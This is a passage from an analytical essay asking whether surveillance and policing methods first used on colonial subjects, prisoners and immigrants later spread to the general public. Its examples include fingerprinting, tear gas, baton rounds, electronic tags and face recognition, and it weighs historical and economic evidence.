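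Gilliard and Golumbia's essay uses the term "luxury surveillance" for surveillance that some people pay for and others would pay to escape. Their example is the GPS tracker, which is a status symbol as an Apple Watch and a punishment as a bulky ankle monitor. In an interview at the University of Virginia School of Law, Gilliard joked that the watch collects a lot more data than the monitor. He does not think buying a device makes it benign. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted in FlowingData's *Luxury surveillance* (2022), he compares Amazon's household gadgets to the surveillance technologies deployed in Detroit and calls them "mechanisms of control".

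The comparison is fair for the data collected, though only the watch's owner is free to take the device off. Neither group got all of these functions first. Offenders wore location trackers before Fitbit existed, but consumers bought motion sensing before parole departments could impose it. Logic describes an ankle monitor called the LOC8 that gained an accelerometer that lets it work like a Fitbit, so a parole officer could know when the wearer is asleep.

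Number-plate readers are a clearer case of the reverse direction, in which a technology used on everyone is later turned on a weaker group. They photograph every passing car. American police use them to find stolen cars and suspects, and private companies collect plates too, partly from cameras on repossession agents' vehicles. Jefferson describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US deportation agency, regularly monitors the national plate database to follow the daily movements of suspected immigrants. In 2025, search logs from Flock Safety, whose cameras many American police forces use, showed local officers giving immigration as the reason for a search. This use of the records threatened people whom the government could deport, but watching immigrants would not have given early warning of the system, because it had recorded all drivers from the start.

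### How a technique moves on

Searching plate records for immigrants is an example of function creep, the use of a system for purposes or people beyond those its operators introduced it for. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term more narrowly than usual, as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". Each step looks like a small extension of the existing use, but the system ends up with a different function. A benefit card is still only a means of payment when another supermarket starts accepting it, but it also becomes a means of supervision when a caseworker starts reading the purchases. Koops adds that people use the term as an accusation, to start a debate about a change that was made without one.

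The term "function creep" describes the change but doesn't explain who makes it. In *Perfecting tyranny* (2014), the American economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall explain the imperial boomerang by arguing that governments use foreign interventions to test methods of control, because the limits that bind them at home are weak or missing abroad. The Future of Freedom Foundation summarises four ways they say these methods can come home. First, intervention concentrates power in central government, which makes local authorities dependent on it and less able to resist. Second, it selects and trains people who are willing and able to control a hostile population. Third, those people later take jobs in government and private companies at home, where they recommend the methods they know. Fourth, equipment developed for use abroad makes it cheaper to control people at home.

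Returning specialists can harm their fellow citizens without intending to, because methods that once seemed extreme can become normal to people who use them every day. The sociologist Julian Go has looked for this channel in American police forces led by veterans of colonial wars. Equipment can also travel without the specialists. Jefferson recounts how the immigration service took an electronic fence that the Defense Department had developed to detect Vietcong fighters and installed it on the Mexican border. The technology reached American soil, but its targets were people crossing from Mexico, so this is closer to sideways spread, from one targeted group to another, than to spread to Americans in general.

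Coyne and Hall do not think the boomerang effect always occurs. An LSE review of their later book, *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), mentions two conditions that help it occur: citizens' fear of outsiders and the consolidation of state power in the name of security. In the book, they say the effects vary and often take a long time to develop, and in their earlier paper they call them sticky but not necessarily permanent. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute, since a method that has not yet been used at home may still be used there later.

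Their channels explain how officials get a new tool, but in a democracy someone usually still has to agree to its use. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, explains how voters can end up with a policy they would have rejected at the start. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision that a person might like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one that the person opposes. He works through an example about cameras on street lamps.

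Suppose that 20 percent of voters oppose police cameras on principle. Another 20 percent want cameras, but only if they have no face recognition and the police soon wipe the tapes. The other 60 percent would like face recognition and permanent archives too. In each of the two groups that favour cameras, 30 percent think the equipment costs too much. Suppose also that any change needs 55 percent support, as a rough allowance for vetoes and inertia.

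| Proposed change | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From no cameras straight to face recognition | 70% of 60 = 42% | Fails |
| From no cameras to plain cameras | 70% of 80 = 56% | Passes |
| From plain cameras to face recognition | All of the 60 = 60% | Passes |

Once the cameras are up, cost is no longer an objection to face recognition, so everyone who liked it in principle can vote for it. Without anyone changing their mind about surveillance, the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about face recognition, the result they like least.

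Voters' attitudes can change too. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* suggests that people who see a rule in force often infer that its reasons are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on them. If a state inspects welfare claimants' purchases on the grounds that taxpayers deserve to know where their money goes, a legislator can make the same argument for inspecting the purchases of students on public grants.

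Judges can extend a practice through precedent. In 1995 the US Supreme Court allowed an Oregon school district to test its athletes for drugs without suspecting any particular student. In 2002 the Court relied on that decision to let an Oklahoma district test pupils in all competitive extracurricular activities, including the choir. Even a right to equal treatment can spread a harm, as Volokh points out. If a court rules that an agency may not fingerprint only benefit claimants, the agency can comply by fingerprinting either nobody or everybody.

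Volokh shows that these mechanisms are possible but not how often they operate. His best historical example is gun registration, which came before confiscation in England, Australia and New York City, but he admits that it's impossible to be sure registration helped cause confiscation. He ends by calling for econometric and historical research.

### Police contracts and face recognition in China

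Companies that have built a tool for one buyer also look for others, and economists have measured this channel better than the rest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese firms that make face recognition. They compared news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

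A booming city might have both more protests and more police spending without one causing the other. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The effect rose to 0.35–0.38 standard deviations. The purchases also seem to have curbed unrest. Where police had bought one standard deviation more face recognition, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest.

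The team then followed the firms that won these contracts. They counted a contract as politically motivated if it was a firm's first government contract, came from a public security agency and followed a quarter of above-median unrest in that prefecture. This is a proxy for the police's motives, which nobody can observe directly. Two years after such a contract, a firm had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers such as shops. Firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. They had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts, which makes it more plausible that the contracts caused the increase.

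The figure for commercial products is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 0.4 to 9.8 products based on its standard error. The estimate based on weather has a narrower range of roughly 1.5 to 6. The researchers sorted the products with a machine-learning model that identified the intended customer correctly about 72 percent of the time.

Watching protesters might help a firm sell to shops because the police supply it with data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested this explanation in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. A face-recognition program needs huge numbers of faces filmed from different angles, and police cameras collect them. An engineer who is busy on a police project can't work on a shop's project at the same time, but both projects can use the same data or the program trained on it. Police work could therefore have increased or reduced a firm's commercial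 output. The researchers compared contracts from prefectures with above-median numbers of police cameras against contracts from prefectures with fewer. Firms with contracts from the prefectures with more cameras released about two more commercial products over three years than firms with the other contracts.

These results support the vendor channel, but they don't single out repression as the cause. In the 2023 study, police contracts that followed unrest led to more commercial software than contracts with other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, in the same conditions. Police contracts that had not followed unrest produced a similar increase, or perhaps a slightly smaller one. Knowing whether a firm has worked for the police therefore helps forecast which face-recognition products will reach shops, but knowing that the police were trying to control protesters adds little. The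 studies also count products rather than injuries, and a software register would not clearly distinguish a shop that uses face recognition to count customers from one that uses it to exclude people on a secret list.

Evidence on exports similarly shows that a technology can spread further than its harms. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. Among the countries analyzed, strong democracies imported an average of 18.2 deals, compared with 8.5 for weak democracies and autocracies. So the technology did reach people with ordinary legal protection. But weak democracies and autocracies bought more of it than their trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots, would suggest. They were also especially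 likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. In mature democracies, the researchers found no such link with unrest and no decline in the quality of elections.

The timing suggests that these governments used the systems for repression, but records of the deals don't show how buyers used them. If the governments did use them for repression, the harm spread mainly to people who already had little protection from their own governments. That would be sideways spread, even though the technology had come into general use.

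### What stops the spread

Courts can stop a practice before it reaches people with more influence. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to take drug tests, noting that the state had no evidence of a drug problem among its elected officials. Testing had already reached railway workers and school athletes, and the Court later allowed it for school choirs. Volokh adds that a firm constitutional limit can make a modest measure safer to support. If a court would forbid face recognition, voters who want plain street cameras can support them without fearing that a later vote will add it.

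Agencies can sometimes avoid court limits on surveillance by buying data. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of a phone's past locations from the phone company. But American agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, much of it collected through ordinary phone apps. Tracking that began with prosperous consumers thus gave the government a way to find people with far fewer rights.

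Cost also protects people, particularly when surveillance takes a lot of staff. A caseworker can read only so many shopping lists in a day. In Volokh's example, a direct move to face recognition would have passed with 60 percent if the cameras had been free, so cost alone prevented it. Software weakens this protection by making each additional person cheaper to watch. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police agencies that bought more face recognition later hired fewer staff, and that a larger share of their workforce moved to skilled desk jobs.

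Some tools do their job badly. Jefferson writes that the "virtual fences" of cameras, sensors and radar on the Mexican border have had limited success. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled the most ambitious of them, SBInet, in 2011 after spending about $1 billion to cover 53 miles of Arizona. But it later returned to the idea and bought surveillance towers from other suppliers. Failure also does little to stop a tool when the people it harms don't decide whether to keep using it. Horizon's errors cost the sub-postmasters money, but on paper they appeared as money owed to the Post Office.

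Voters may turn against a tool once it affects them. Volokh's arithmetic doesn't account for this, because street cameras film everyone from the beginning. Suppose the police already use face recognition on parolees, and a third of the 60 percent of voters who favour it want it used only on groups like parolees. A proposal to use it on everyone would then get 40 percent and fail. The selfishness that lets a harm start with a vulnerable group can also keep it there, and in that case the early harm is a poor warning for everyone else.

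Red-light cameras in Houston, Texas, fined ordinary drivers, who voted in November 2010 to get rid of them, and the city switched them off for good the following year. Drivers knew about the cameras because fines arrived in the post, but plate readers send no notice, and most drivers have no idea who has searched for their car. To organise, people also need to know that others have the same problem. Many sub-postmasters recalled that when they rang the Post Office's helpline about missing money, staff told them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. A group of them didn't form an alliance until 2009, and it took another ten years to win in the High Court.

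## Colonial policing methods that came home, and those that did not

In 1858 William Herschel, a British magistrate in Bengal, had a road contractor named Rajyadhar Konai press his inked hand onto the back of a contract. Herschel hoped the print would stop Konai from denying later that he had signed. In 1877, as magistrate of the Hooghly district, he began taking fingerprints from government pensioners, people registering deeds, and prisoners. This made it harder for relatives to collect a dead man's pension, or for a convict to pay someone else to serve his sentence. Fingerprinting is the best-known example of a colonial method that was brought back to Britain, where Scotland Yard adopted it before it spread to much of the world.

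### Fingerprinting

A large collection of prints is useful only if clerks can search it. Edward Henry, who ran the Bengal police in the 1890s, introduced a filing system that two of his Indian officers, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, did much to develop. Clerks noted which of a person's ten fingers had a whorl, a pattern that circles a central point. Two possibilities for each finger gave 1,024 groups, and a clerk with a new set of prints had to search only one of them. British India adopted the system in 1897, and the Bengal police later exported it. It replaced a scheme of body measurements they had imported from Europe, which Alphonse Bertillon had devised to identify suspects in Paris.

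Henry moved to Scotland Yard in 1901 and opened a fingerprint bureau there in July. The lead time was four years counting from adoption across British India, 24 from Hooghly and 43 from Konai. Julian Go argues in his book *Policing Empires* that the British accepted fingerprinting without controversy because it was aimed at groups treated as a separate and inferior race. Booth (2024) accepts this in a review of the book. But the Home Office mainly wanted to recognise repeat offenders who gave false names, and most of those were white Britons. Their status as convicts may be enough to explain why few people objected.

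The empire "served as an important laboratory for the metropolis", according to *Imposing Colonial Legal Identities in India*. But people outside the empire were also experimenting with fingerprinting. Henry Faulds, a Scottish doctor at a Tokyo hospital, proposed in 1880 that fingerprints could identify criminals. In 1892 police in Argentina, an independent country, used a bloody print to solve a double murder. Britain would probably have adopted fingerprinting within a few years even if Herschel had never gone to Bengal.

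The harm spread less readily than the technique. Under the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871, officials in India could register whole communities as hereditary criminals and restrict where they went. A revised act of 1911 let officials take registered people's fingerprints at any time, which made it much harder to escape the register by changing one's name. Scotland Yard had been using fingerprints since 1901, so nobody in London could have taken the 1911 act as a warning before adopting them. The nearest equivalent appeared in another colony rather than in Britain. Henry had spent part of 1900 organising police in South Africa, and in 1907 the Transvaal required Indian and Chinese men to register with their fingerprints. Mohandas Gandhi led his first campaign of mass civil disobedience against the requirement.

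Some enthusiasts did want to fingerprint everyone. The province of Buenos Aires approved a universal register in 1916 and scrapped it the following year. In the 1930s J. Edgar Hoover's Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) invited Americans to send in their prints, and civic clubs organised drives. The American Civil Liberties Union responded in 1938 with a pamphlet called *Thumbs Down!* Congress never required all citizens to give fingerprints, but in 1940 it required non-citizens aged 14 and over to do so, and nearly five million registered. In Britain, Parliament approved a national identity register with fingerprints in 2006, and the next government abolished it. India has gone furthest towards a universal system, with more than a billion people fingerprinted for Aadhaar, the national identity number. Manual workers there whose fingertips have worn smooth sometimes can't prove who they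 are when they collect their rations.

Most people who use a fingerprint every day now use it to unlock a phone, a practice Apple popularized with the iPhone 5s in 2013. The fingerprint data is stored on the phone, and the owner can switch the feature off and type a code instead. American courts disagree about whether police can force a suspect to unlock a phone with a finger. Apart from that risk, phone owners are in a very different position from families on the criminal tribes register.

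Fingerprinting has nevertheless harmed people with ordinary legal protection. In 1997 Scottish experts wrongly matched a print at a murder scene to Shirley McKie, a police detective who said she had never been inside the house. Prosecutors charged her with perjury, and a jury acquitted her in 1999. In 2004 the FBI jailed Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, for two weeks after wrongly matching him to a print from the Madrid train bombings. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the prints of people whom no court had convicted. These cases amount to a partial spread of harm. They don't much resemble the harm in India, where fingerprints hurt registered families by identifying them correctly.

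### Manila to Washington and Berkeley

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and then fought Filipinos who wanted independence. In Manila, an army officer named Ralph Van Deman ran an intelligence office that kept cards on influential Filipinos, recording their appearance, property, relatives and loyalties. In *Policing America's Empire* (2009), the historian Alfred McCoy describes how Van Deman set up a new army intelligence section in Washington when the United States entered the First World War in 1917, about sixteen years after his work in Manila. The section watched German Americans, socialists and trade unionists, with help from the American Protective League, a volunteer group of about 250,000 members.

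The League's activities soon affected other people. In September 1918 its volunteers joined soldiers and police in stopping tens of thousands of men around New York to check whether they had registered for the draft. Most had done nothing wrong. This harm was broader, but checking draft cards in the street did not obviously derive from an index of Filipino notables. European governments also kept files on dissidents, so the army could have learned the practice from them. The wartime surveillance seems to be a case of partial spread, and the government wound much of it down afterwards. Van Deman retired in 1929 but kept collecting files on suspected subversives at his home in San Diego until he died in 1952.

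August Vollmer fought in the Philippines as a young soldier and took charge of policing in Berkeley, California, in 1905. Go tells the story in an essay excerpted by Bunk, a website that collects writing on American history. Leading citizens were worried about Chinese gangsters, and Vollmer's supporters argued that a man who had fought Filipino guerrillas was the right person to get rid of the gangsters. His first campaigns included raids on Chinese gambling houses, and his officers arrested foreigners at higher rates than native-born residents. He also used pin mapping, marking incidents on a map to see where to send patrols. A newspaper of the time said he was using methods he had learned while chasing pirates on the Pasig River in the Philippines.

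Other returning soldiers did similar work, and Bunk credits them with mobile patrols, field communications and marksmanship training. The Diplomat's *How America's Wars in Asia Militarized the Police at Home* (2020) adds that many of them had been involved with the Philippine Constabulary, a force that blurred the line between soldiers and police. They tried their methods on out-groups first, and the methods eventually became normal in American policing. Radio patrol cars also bring help to burgled shopkeepers, so the spread of radios is not in itself the spread of a harm. The documented harm spread sideways, from Filipinos to Chinese residents of Berkeley and, under a reforming chief named James Robinson, to African Americans in Philadelphia. The lead time in Berkeley was about seven years.

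Go developed a general explanation from these cases in *The Imperial Origins of American Policing* (*American Journal of Sociology*, 2020). He argues that city police departments in the early twentieth century borrowed tactics and forms of organisation that the army had developed to conquer and rule foreigners, a process he calls "imperial feedback". The borrowers, whom he calls "imperial importers", were often veterans. They saw minorities at home as similar to the colonial subjects they had fought, so the same methods seemed suitable.

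A simpler explanation than Go's is that American police already admired the army. Jacobin's *American Police Have Always Been Militarized* (2022) describes military drill in the Boston police in the 1880s and a New York commissioner, Abram Duryée, who liked to drill his men to exhaustion. Go lists mounted units among the methods from the Philippines, but Miller, another reviewer of his book, notes that Savannah, Georgia, had mounted police in the 1850s. They came from the slave patrols, armed groups that had policed enslaved people. These earlier examples don't refute Go, because Vollmer's contemporaries themselves made the connection with the Philippines, but they make it hard to say how different American policing would have been without the colony.

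Some of Vollmer's projects did not spread, even though he became president of the International Association of Chiefs of Police in 1921 and advised departments in Los Angeles, Chicago and Detroit. One was to have psychiatrists identify children likely to become delinquent so that the authorities could intervene early. According to *The 'Predelinquent' and the Community*, the psychiatrist William Healy found in 1933 that Berkeley was one of only two police departments seriously doing such work. Chicago adopted patrol cars, as Berkeley had, but not the psychiatric work, so Berkeley's practices were an imperfect guide to what would happen there.

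British police forces also employed many veterans of colonial wars, but by Booth's account, Go finds no similar rise in militarization there in the same period. Charles Warren, who had commanded troops in southern Africa, ran London's Metropolitan Police from 1886. On "Bloody Sunday" in November 1887, his men attacked a left-wing rally in Trafalgar Square, injuring hundreds of people and killing three. Go argues that this treatment of white Englishmen turned the public against Warren and forced him out. The link is weaker than that, since Warren resigned a year later during a quarrel with the Home Secretary. Still, Britain's police had many colonial veterans but adopted few colonial methods, so having a veteran in charge was by itself a poor predictor of militarization.

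By the 1950s, the presence of veterans in an American police department would have been almost useless as a sign that it was about to adopt military tactics, because veterans were so common. Stuart Schrader, a historian of policing, estimates in *Cops at War* (2021) that between a fifth and a third of American police were by then veterans of the Second World War or the occupations that followed.

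### Vietnam and American streets

According to Go, a Vietnam veteran named John Nelson helped create the first special weapons and tactics (SWAT) unit in the Los Angeles police in 1967. Nelson had compared riots in American cities with uprisings in Vietnam and British Africa, and thought something like the army's reconnaissance units could put down the riots. The unit's first significant action was a raid on the Los Angeles headquarters of the Black Panther Party.

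Schrader's book *Badges Without Borders* connects SWAT with the later rise of "broken windows" policing, in which officers pursue minor disorder, such as public drinking, in the belief that this prevents serious crime. Schrader thinks the idea grew out of the counterinsurgency theory of the 1960s, in which police tried to control the whole behaviour of a population. In a discussion of the book by Nisa, Agee and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-8*, the historian Christopher Agee asks why the idea then took nearly thirty years to reach the streets, and he attributes the delay mostly to money. Philadelphia had 20 percent fewer officers in 1994 than in 1979, New York lost about 5,000, and police unions resisted moving the remaining officers to new work. A 1994 federal law removed much of the obstacle by paying for more police. Because of this delay, anyone who treated SWAT as a warning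 in 1969 would have seemed mistaken for a generation.

CS gas, a strong form of tear gas, came home much faster. American forces were using it in Vietnam by 1965, and in May 1969 the National Guard dropped it on a protest at the University of California, Berkeley. The geographer Megan Ybarra writes in the same roundtable that her father, who had just come back from Vietnam, was studying in the library that day and was gassed for the only time in his life. Gas drifts, so it reaches bystanders in a way that a raid on a particular address does not, and this case counts as partial spread.

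Officials defended CS gas as a way to get white police to fire fewer guns at Black crowds. But Ybarra points out that police killings rose from an average of 245 a year to 359 between 1950 and 1973. The American population grew by about 40 percent over the same years, so this 47 percent rise barely changed the risk per person. The figures are evidence that gas did not replace guns, but much weaker evidence that it made policing deadlier.

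Baltimore tried a more recent military import and gave it up. *Laundering Militarization* (Katzenstein, 2023) describes aircraft cameras that Ross McNutt, an Air Force-trained engineer, developed for the war in Iraq. From 2016 his company photographed East and West Baltimore, the city's majority-Black areas, once a second so that analysts could trace people's movements to and from a crime. The police told neither the public nor the mayor. The flights resumed openly in 2020 as a trial, but the city had already ended the programme when a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that it was probably unconstitutional. McNutt's company had also flown its cameras over Ciudad Juárez in Mexico and Dayton, Ohio, and in 2012 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department tested them over Compton, a poor city where most people are Latino or Black. Dayton is more mixed, but most of the people under the cameras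 had little political influence, so the closest label for this case is sideways spread.

### Northern Ireland's baton rounds and water cannon

Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom, and people there disagree bitterly about whether it is a colony. It is still a good test of the boomerang thesis because the government in London was responsible for security both there and in England during most of the conflict that began in the late 1960s. If methods of control come home easily, those used in Northern Ireland should also have been used in England.

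CS gas was one of the methods that came home to England. Police first used it in Derry in August 1969. Twelve years later, in July 1981, police in Liverpool fired it during riots in Toxteth, a poor district with a large Black population and very bad relations with the police. Its use had therefore spread from one vulnerable group to another rather than to the wider public.

Baton rounds are large blunt projectiles meant to knock people down or drive them back. The British had fired wooden ones in Hong Kong, and the army brought a rubber version to Northern Ireland in 1970. Plastic rounds replaced the rubber ones over the following years. Between 1970 and 2005 soldiers and police there fired about 125,000 rubber and plastic rounds, which killed 17 people, or about one for every 7,400 rounds. Several of the dead were children, including Francis Rowntree, who was eleven when a soldier shot him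 in Belfast in 1972.

After the riots of 1981, the government let police in England keep plastic baton rounds as a last resort. Officers took them to the Broadwater Farm estate in north London in October 1985, when rioters killed a policeman, but did not fire them. Police did not fire them in the riots of August 2011 either. Since the early 2000s, police in Great Britain have used baton rounds instead of bullets against individuals, such as a man threatening people with a knife. This differs from using them against crowds, and is probably less harmful than using bullets. More than forty years after baton rounds began to harm crowds in Northern Ireland, that harm had not spread to crowds in Great Britain.

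Water cannon, which police in Derry turned on civil rights marchers in October 1968, came close to being used in London. In 2014 Boris Johnson, then mayor, bought three second-hand machines from the German federal police for about £218,000, although the Home Secretary had not yet licensed their use. Dietrich Wagner, a retired engineer who had lost most of his sight when police used water cannon on a protest in Stuttgart in 2010, went to London to argue against them. Theresa May, the Home Secretary, refused the licence in July 2015. She cited the risk of serious injuries, including broken spines, doubted that the machines would work against fast-moving rioters, and thought they would damage public trust in the police. London spent more than £320,000 on the machines, including refitting and other costs, and the next mayor sold all three in 2018 for about £11,000.

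May's objections applied equally well in Belfast, where police kept their water cannon. They used them again, along with baton rounds, during riots in Ballymena in June 2025. People in Northern Ireland had lived with both weapons for over half a century. Their experience poorly predicted what Londoners would face, but it may still have been useful evidence. Seventeen deaths gave English politicians and police chiefs a good reason to hesitate, and if that is why they hesitated, the prediction failed because people acted on the warning. May's refusal doesn't show that this was the reason, since injuries in Germany also featured in the London debate.

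In France, by contrast, a type of weapon first issued mainly to police in poor suburbs was later used on a wider public. Police squads in those suburbs, where many families come from former colonies, began receiving the Flash-Ball, a gun that fires rubber balls, in 1995. Its successors were in general use when the "yellow vest" protests over fuel taxes began in late 2018. Many of the protesters were white people from small towns who had seldom encountered riot police. About two dozen people lost an eye, most of them to rubber projectiles. Residents of the suburbs had been complaining about such injuries for years.

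### The outcomes side by side

The lead times below run from the first clear use on the earlier group to the first on the later one.

| Method | First group | Later group | Lead time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint records | Pensioners, deed-holders and prisoners in Bengal, 1877 | British prisoners, 1901, and later some people with ordinary protection | 24 years | Partial spread |
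| Army intelligence files | Filipinos, about 1901 | German Americans, socialists and trade unionists, 1917, then men of draft age | 16 years | Partial spread |
| Vollmer's patrol methods | Filipinos, from 1898 | Chinese residents of Berkeley, from 1905 | About 7 years | Sideways spread |
| CS gas, United States | People in Vietnam, by 1965 | Students and bystanders, 1969 | About 4 years | Partial spread |
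| CS gas, United Kingdom | Residents of Derry, 1969 | Residents of Toxteth, 1981 | 12 years | Sideways spread |
| Aerial cameras | Iraqis, about 2007 | Residents of Compton, 2012, and Black residents of Baltimore, 2016 | About 5 years | Sideways spread |
| Rubber-ball guns, France | Residents of poor suburbs, 1995 | Yellow vest protesters, 2018 | 23 years | Partial spread |
| Baton rounds, United Kingdom | Crowds in Northern Ireland, 1970 | No crowds in Great Britain | None | No spread |
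| Water cannon, United Kingdom | Marchers in Derry, 1968 | No crowds in Great Britain | None | No spread |

None of the nine harms became general. Four reached some people with ordinary protection, so a supporter of the early-warning claim could report a predictive value of 44 percent and a critic could report zero. Neither number is very reliable. Historians remember these methods because they came home or because somebody fought to stop them, and colonial governments used many others, such as collective fines on villages, whose later use nobody traced. The table also lacks a comparison group of methods first used on people with ordinary rights. The lead times, which are more informative, run from four to 24 years, far too wide a range to plan around.

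### Whether "boomerang" is the right picture

Many historians of policing doubt that methods of control move like a boomerang, leaving one place and coming back to it. Schrader found police, soldiers and advisers travelling in several directions at once during the Cold War. The US Office of Public Safety trained police in more than fifty countries, and its staff also dealt with the federal agency that funded police at home. In his introduction to the roundtable, Richard Nisa compares policing at home and counterinsurgency abroad to the two strands of a double helix, both part of one project. Bunk's *The Police Know Guerrilla Warfare*, a review of Schrader's book, calls this history "a messy story" for the same reason.

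It can be hard to say whether even a single method came home. Ybarra describes a programme in which American aid officials sent police into primary schools in countries such as Guatemala, hoping that young children would let slip their families' secrets. She traces its influence to Drug Abuse Resistance Education, which began in Los Angeles in the 1980s and sent police officers to speak to schoolchildren across the country. Most of those American children were lectured about drugs, which is much milder than becoming informants in a counterinsurgency.

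*Beyond boomerang* (Morefield, 2020) argues that the usual picture misses the "complex, fugal relationship" between racist state power inside the United States and its expressions abroad. In a fugue, several voices take up the same theme at different times, and a listener who comes in halfway can't tell which had it first. *Colonial Lives of the Carceral Archipelago* (Axster, Danewid and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case, following policing methods over longer routes. Robert Peel developed his ideas on policing while governing Ireland and used them in London when he founded the Metropolitan Police in 1829. Northern US cities copied London in the 1830s. Canada's mounted police, founded in 1873, hired many veterans of the Irish force and went on to police Indigenous nations. Methods also passed between colonies without going through London.

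A more radical objection is that violence of this kind never had to come home because it was already there. Lauren Wilcox, one of Axster's co-authors, quotes the scholar Alison Howell's line that "war has always been at home in America". Katzenstein likewise calls American policing "always already militarized", pointing to slave patrols and to the Texas Rangers, who massacred Mexicans and Native people. This is a fair correction to anyone who imagines a peaceful past, but it is hard to use as a theory, because if police have always been at war with the people they control, nothing could count as evidence that they are becoming more warlike. Higate (2025), in an admiring review of Go's book, wanted it to address Howell's argument and say more about class.

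The new police may have targeted the whole working class from the start. Go argues that the early London police set out to control Irish migrants, and arrest records show that they arrested Irish people disproportionately. Miller replies that the government was at least as afraid of English workers, who were demanding the vote. Booth makes the same point about Manchester, where the Irish-born were only about an eighth of the population in 1841 and cotton manufacturers wanted to discipline all their workers. If Miller and Booth are right, the treatment of the Irish gave English workers no early warning, because the police targeted both groups at the same time.

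Because policing methods circulate among many places, colonies are less special as a source of forecasts. Someone in Boston in 1850 who wanted to know about armed mounted police should have looked to Savannah rather than abroad. Forecasters should also watch the people who connect places. In the Harvard flu study, the best sentinels were students with many friends. The equivalent in policing is a training school or an association of police chiefs where officers from different countries compare methods. These links are a reason to check whether a method is spreading, but they don't guarantee that it will. Belfast and London were very closely connected, yet police in London never used baton rounds against crowds, as police in Belfast did.

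Go has answers to much of this criticism. He does not claim that everything military in policing came from the colonies, and he concedes that the founders of New York's police were not always aware of their model's colonial side. He also uses the word "feedback", which Miller prefers because it allows for changes at each stage. His disagreement with Schrader has narrowed too, since the two edited *Imperial Entanglements of Policing* together, and "entanglement" describes a network better than it describes a simple return from the colonies. Even within such a network, historians can date the movement of a particular method, such as the filing system Henry carried from Calcutta to London in 1901.

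Go's account of when colonial methods come home makes his argument harder to use as a warning. The Harvard Kennedy School's *A discussion with Julian Go* (2025) summarises his finding that police became more militarized when perceived racial threat rose. Booth adds that white majorities accepted colonial tactics against other people but rejected them in their own neighbourhoods. If both are right, harm in a colony is a reasonable warning to minorities in the ruling country. It has mostly been a false alarm for the white majority, largely because they could refuse such tactics.

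## Technologies first used on prisoners and welfare claimants

Prisoners and welfare claimants live under the same government as everyone else, so a method first tried on them is closer to general use than one first tried in Manila or Belfast. The early-warning claim should therefore be better supported here than it was for colonial policing.

### Electronic tags

In 1983 Jack Love, a judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, ordered a man who had violated his probation to wear a radio tag on his ankle. The tag signalled to a box on the man's home telephone line, and the box alerted the authorities if he went out of range during his curfew. Many later tags use GPS satellites to record the wearer's position wherever he goes.

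Electronic tags keep some people out of jail, but they also harm wearers. Wearers have reported swelling, blisters and sores, and some have paid half their income in fees to monitoring companies, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Is an Extension of Mass Incarceration*. The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to Electronic Monitoring* cites a 2021 law school survey in which 90 percent of respondents said their ankle monitors had harmed their physical health, and one in five said they had received electric shocks. A flat battery can also be mistaken for an escape and send the wearer back to jail.

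Courts began tagging some defendants awaiting trial within a few years of Love's experiment, but the large increases are recent. WitnessLA reports that Los Angeles County had 24 defendants on pretrial tags in 2015 and 1,284 in 2021. In Harris County, Texas, the number rose from 27 to nearly 4,000 between 2019 and 2021, according to Truthout's *We Need a New Paradigm to Halt the Unprecedented Growth*. *Electronic Prisons* (Elican, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) links the national growth to the spread of COVID-19 in jails, bail reform and support from both parties for locking up fewer people.

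Most of these defendants have little influence, so monitoring them may not count as broader harm, even though the law presumes them innocent and any citizen can be arrested. According to Criminal Legal News, Black people were about 23 percent of Chicago's population in 2021 and 74 percent of those on monitors. Rich defendants are monitored too, usually because a judge has let them go home instead of sending them to jail.

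Electronic monitoring spread to immigrants next. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has bought its monitoring equipment from one company, BI Incorporated, since 2004, which was 21 years after the Albuquerque tag. *Immigration Detention Abolition and the Violence of Digital Cages* (Sherman-Stokes, 2024) reports that ICE monitored about 1,700 people in 2005. The Vera Institute of Justice's *People on Electronic Monitoring* puts the figure at 103,900 in 2021 and 360,000 in 2022, when the criminal courts had roughly another 150,000 people on monitors. Only about one American adult in 500 was then under any form of electronic monitoring. After almost forty years, the harm had spread to defendants and immigrants but had barely reached anyone else.

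Most of the people ICE was monitoring in 2022 used a phone app called SmartLINK instead of wearing a tag. The app prompts users to send a selfie, which it checks with face recognition. The Center for American Progress says it can also collect the phone's location at check-in. Nearly 300,000 people were using SmartLINK in December 2022 and just under 160,000 in March 2024, according to TRAC's *ICE Increases Use of GPS Monitoring for Immigrants in Alternatives to Detention* (2024).

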